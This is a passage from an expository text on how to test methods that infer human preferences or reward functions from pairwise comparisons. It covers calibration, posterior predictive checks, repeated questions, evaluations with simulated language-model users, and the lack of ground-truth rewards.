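Their main score also favours single estimates over posteriors. Averaged over all configurations, the posterior mode scored 0.846 for pairwise order and the full posterior 0.805. A posterior's score is the probability it gives to the correct order, while a single estimate scores 1 or 0. If a posterior correctly gives a 70% chance that A is better, it scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while always picking A scores 0.70. The gap is therefore not evidence that the posterior described its uncertainty badly. The two methods also used somewhat different priors.

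### Predicting choices the model has not seen

A model can be tested on real choices without assuming anything about the true rewards. The analyst fits the model to some of the comparisons and uses it to predict the rest. The share of correct predictions is easy to understand, but its maximum depends on the pairs being compared. If the true reward difference is 0.5, even the true reward function predicts only 62% of choices correctly. The average negative logarithm of the predicted probabilities is more informative because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

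A calibration curve shows whether predictions of 80% come true 80% of the time. The analyst groups comparisons by predicted probability and calculates how often people chose the predicted option in each group. Predictions that are too extreme suggest overfitting or careless raters. Distinguishing 80% from 82% by two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons, so finding small errors requires a lot of data.

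Grouping can also hide large errors. In the 60/40 example, the model predicts that 78% of people choose A over C and 82% choose B over C, but the true shares are 60% and 100%. If both pairs fall in one group and appear equally often, the average prediction and the average share are both 80%. The curve looks perfect there even though each prediction is off by about 18 points. Checking each pair separately would reveal the errors.

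The analyst also has to decide which data to set aside for testing. If the same raters appear in both the fitting data and the test data, the test measures how well the model predicts more answers from those raters. To test predictions for new people, the analyst can set aside all the answers from some raters, or all the answers to some prompts to test predictions for new questions.

Shen and colleagues' results show that held-out choices can add to a coverage test. They mixed the maximum-likelihood weights with equal weights and used 100 held-out comparisons to choose the proportions. With 25 comparisons per user, equal weights alone gave the best predictions for captions and stories. With 100 comparisons per user, the best mixture for stories was still 60% equal weights, compared with 25% for captions and 20% for radiology summaries.

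Grillo and Zappalà prove a guarantee about prediction that holds for any sequence of answers, however inconsistent. The program predicts each session's answers before it sees them. Its total log loss exceeds that of the best single value function, chosen afterwards, by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of answers, so the average excess per answer approaches zero. Their simulations showed the same logarithmic growth. But the best single function may be misleading, as in the 60/40 example, and a program that matches its predictions could make the same mistake.

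### Looking for cycles and differences between raters

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced data like the real data. The analyst draws reward functions from the posterior, simulates a set of choices from each, and calculates the same statistic for the simulated and real data. If the real value is far outside the simulated range, the model fails to capture that feature of the data.

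The number of cycles is a useful statistic when each person compares several pairs. Suppose 100 people from the 60/40 example each compare A with B, B with C and A with C. The fitted model treats a person's three choices as independent, so it predicts that about 16 people will produce a cycle, but none will because everyone follows their own ranking. This shows that individuals are more consistent than the model predicts, which suggests that they disagree with one another.

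Detecting differences between raters requires another statistic. In the formality example, 100 raters answered ten questions each, and 60% of all their choices were formal. Simulated data would reproduce that share because the analyst fitted the model to it. But the standard deviation of the raters' individual shares would be about 15 percentage points in the simulated data and 30 in the real data. Comparing the two would reveal the dependence that made the posterior overconfident.

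Checks of this kind cannot find errors that leave the fit unchanged, such as the constant bias towards a familiar format discussed earlier.

### Asking the same people again

Asking the same person a question twice helps separate noise from disagreement. If 60% of a group choose A over B, every member might have a 60% chance of choosing A each time, or 60% might always choose A and 40% always choose B. A single round of answers looks the same in both cases. If the question is asked again, 52% of people would repeat their answer in the first case, and everyone would in the second.

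Repeating questions is useful for BBQ, which can misclassify a minority's taste as carelessness. A rater who guesses has about a one in a thousand chance of giving ten matching answers to ten repeated questions, while someone with a firm minority preference will match every time. Researchers need to leave enough time between rounds, because people who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are. A lasting bias, such as trust in a confident tone, also produces matching answers.

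Few of the methods discussed here ask about the same pair more than once. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek ask about each pair at most once, as is customary with their type of question, although their formulas would allow repeats.

Shen and colleagues used language models as simulated users and had them judge every pair twice, once in each order. This detects a preference for whichever option comes first. But they kept only the choices that agreed across the two orders, which can make preferences look stronger. If a user picks the better option 73% of the time and the two judgements are independent, the user picks it in 88% of the pairs kept. This filtering squares the odds, so a reward difference of 1 looks like a difference of 2. Feedback from real users, who normally answer once, would be noisier.

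### Judging the finished product

A posterior may be useful even if its intervals hardly narrow, and comparing outputs can show this. Shen and colleagues tested personalisation with simulated users, including a fiction editor who values restraint and a children's librarian who wants clear stories with warm endings. After 100 comparisons per user, blends based on the posterior mean won 91.7% of decided contests against an even blend on radiology summaries, 77.1% on captions and 64.3% on stories. They already had an advantage after 10 comparisons. The users' choices had therefore moved the weights in a helpful direction, which the coverage test could not show.

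In the same comparisons, users often preferred blends based on maximum likelihood, as described in the first section, even though the maximum likelihood weights were much less stable than the posterior mean weights. On radiology summaries with 100 comparisons, the average distance between weights fitted to different samples of a user's choices was 0.81 for maximum likelihood and 0.47 for the posterior mean, on a scale from 0 to 2. Stability is a poor guide to quality, since an even blend has the same weights whatever the user chooses.

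Another check suggests that part of the problem lies in how the system uses the weights. Shen and colleagues used the inferred reward to score captions from the blended model and 42 alternatives. In 125 of 126 cases, a single-criterion expert scored higher than the blend. So even if the inferred weights were right, mixing experts in those proportions generally didn't maximise the reward those weights imply. But a higher inferred reward doesn't guarantee that users prefer the result. On radiology summaries, blending did better than choosing the candidate with the highest inferred reward.

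On captions, a model that Shen and colleagues trained directly on a user's 100 comparisons, without inferring weights, won 92% of decided contests against the posterior-mean blend. The blend takes less compute because it needs no new training for each user, but this result shows how much quality it can lose.

In most of these contests, the language model that supplied a user's feedback also judged the outputs, so a system could do well by learning that model's habits. On stories, the personalised model still beat an even blend when a different language model was the judge, which makes such learning less likely to explain the whole advantage. In the one human test, an author of the paper gave feedback on captions in two roles, a picture-book reader and a magazine editor. The personalised model beat the even blend by 44 to 8 with 48 ties for the reader, and by 84 to 7 with 9 ties for the editor.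 The annotator didn't know which model had produced each caption, but knew the hypothesis and was following instructions instead of expressing personal taste.

### No record of the true reward

Researchers can test a method on simulated people whose true rewards they know, but they have to assume how those rewards turn into choices. When they test it on real people, they can observe the choices but have no independent record of what those people value. A method that wrongly infers a preference from a human bias can pass both kinds of test if the simulation leaves out the bias and it appears in both the held-out choices and the choices used to fit the method.

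Researchers often use a larger set of choices as a reference in place of the missing record. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* does this for ConHa and three other datasets. The paper's three methods all put the same option first in each full dataset, which the researchers take as support for the reference. But all three methods are versions of the Bradley–Terry model, so they may share the same errors. The official compression leaderboard is more independent, though it also comes from people's pairwise choices.

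The paper also reports that raters who agreed more with the final ranking tended to get higher quality scores from BBQ, with correlations of 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones. This confirms that the method works as intended, but it can't show that the high-scoring raters were better judges, because BBQ calculates quality from agreement.

Simulations can show how far a complete dataset may be from the truth. In Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's experiments with 15 options and a noise level of 0.5, using all 105 possible comparisons identified the best option in only 67.5% of runs. A method that always agreed with the complete data would therefore get a perfect score when tested against that data, but would choose the wrong option about a third of the time.

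Tasks with a known answer narrow the gap. In the earlier experiment with tilted bars, for example, real people made choices that the experimenters could mark as right or wrong. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek similarly suggest that judgements about objective magnitudes would allow an outside check. One of their examples uses judgements about the consumption of seven drinks, which sales records could in principle verify, but they compare their results only with the ranking from the full set of judgements.

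Experimenters can also set the reward themselves by paying participants according to their choices, a design economists call induced value. For example, a participant might earn €1 for every red token and 50 cents for every blue one, and choose between pairs of bundles of tokens. For someone who cares only about the money, the true ratio of the weights is 2 to 1. The analyst can then check whether 90% intervals for the ratio contain 2 for about 90% of participants. Unlike a simulation, this test includes real fatigue, inattention and misunderstanding.

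The results might not carry over to choices between chatbot answers, because adding up tokens is very different from noticing a false claim in a fluent paragraph. A closer test would plant known errors in some answers and tell raters to judge only accuracy. The analyst would then know which answer was better by that standard, and could measure how often the posterior favoured the wrong one. This test would not show how much a person values accuracy compared with warmth or brevity.
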